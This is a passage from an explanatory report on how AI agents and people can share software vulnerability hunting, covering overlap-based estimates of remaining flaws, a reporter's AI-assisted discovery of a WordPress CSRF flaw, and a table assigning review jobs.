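AnonVul shows that a large overlap between agents' findings could misleadingly suggest that few flaws remain. Most of the flaws the agents found were found by at least two of them, but all the agents missed another 69. If every agent fails to work out a certain kind of access rule, the flaws that violate it contribute nothing to the estimate of how many remain.

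Other mistakes push the estimate up. Suppose 10 of the 40 findings and 10 of the 30 were false, and none of these were among the 10 shared flaws. Removing the false findings lowers the estimate from 120 to (30 × 20) ÷ 10 = 60. A team should therefore confirm the findings before using the formula. The estimate will also be too high if the team tells the second agent to avoid areas the first one covered.

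The two searches also need to examine the same version of the code. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two tools that Google uses on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Over six months, the Big Sleep agent found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. Such comparisons tend to underestimate overlap, probably because developers fix a flaw after one tool reports it, so the other can't find it. In dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, Groß estimated the overlap at roughly 60%.

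The estimated total depends heavily on how much the two tools' findings overlap. If overlap means the share of vulnerabilities found by either tool that both found, an overlap of 25% gives an estimate of about 101 vulnerabilities, and 60% gives about 54. The tools found at least 50 between them in either case, so many would remain under the first estimate and almost none under the second.

A team can get a more useful estimate by combining searches that are likely to make different mistakes, so an agent and a person who knows the product are a better pair than two runs of one model. The person should finish before seeing the agent's findings, because reading them first would make the two lists more alike. Even then, the team is safer treating the result as a rough minimum.

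### How much expertise does the person need?

In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes how he used two free AI models to find, test and report a cross-site request forgery flaw in six hours. Otto is a reporter at the news site CyberScoop and had no coding experience. The flaw was in a WordPress plugin used on more than 40,000 sites, and an outside organization validated it a day later.

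The models did much of what an expert would normally do. Gemini suggested looking at WordPress plugins, particularly those that manage files. It gave Otto a term to search for in the code and introduced him to the token that WordPress plugins use to check that a request came from an intended page. Otto treated the unfamiliar terms "like directions on a map".

Otto still made several useful decisions. He wanted software with enough users for a flaw to matter, but not a Linux distribution that thousands of researchers had already examined. He chose the plugin, ran the tests and sent the report to an organization that could judge it. This work required persistence and some familiarity with the security industry, which he covers as a reporter, but he didn't need to know how to write code.

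The type of flaw also helped. Protection against cross-site request forgery works much the same way in every WordPress plugin, so a model can learn the rule from public documentation. Otto didn't have to work out which employees should be able to read which company documents. His success is good evidence that a beginner can find a common type of flaw, but it provides little information about flaws like the one in WorkOS's Magic Auth. It is also a single case, and a reporter who had found nothing might not have written an article.

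Public vulnerability records provide broader evidence that newcomers are finding flaws. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 people and organizations credited in these records in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier. First-time finders received 70% of the credits. Although the records seldom name the tools used and some of the newcomers may be experienced professionals, finding a flaw clearly no longer requires an established reputation.

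Judging a flaw can take more expertise than finding it. Otto could rely on someone else to validate his report. A company that lets inexperienced staff run agents on its own code needs someone to validate their findings, or the staff may send its developers a long list of false alarms.

### Dividing the work

The evidence favours giving agents most of the reading, and giving people the decisions that depend on what the company wants.

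| Job | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write the access rules and accepted risks | People who know the product, starting from a list that an agent drafts | Only they can decide what the company intended |
| Read every route, including old code | Agents, preferably running at least two different models | They can cover more code, and different models find different flaws |
| Examine the login, sign-up and invitation code | A security expert as well as the agents | A mistake there can affect every user, and the expert may miss different flaws |
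| Reproduce each finding | An agent on a test copy, with a person checking serious or unclear cases | Agents can repeat tests cheaply but sometimes misread the result |
| Set the severity and approve the fix | Someone who knows how customers use the product | The code may not show who has which permissions or how customers set it up |
| Decide when to stop | The person responsible for the product | Somebody has to accept the risk of the flaws that remain |

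The person who decides when to stop should have a list of unexamined routes, the number of confirmed flaws found by only one search, and the agents' test results on past flaws. If the latest search found several serious flaws that every earlier search missed, the team should keep looking.

Developers at a small company with no security expert can still write the rules and run the agents, because they know what the product is for. If they can afford only a few days with an outside expert, they should probably spend them on the login code and the findings they can't resolve themselves. An agent can read the rest of the code before the expert arrives.
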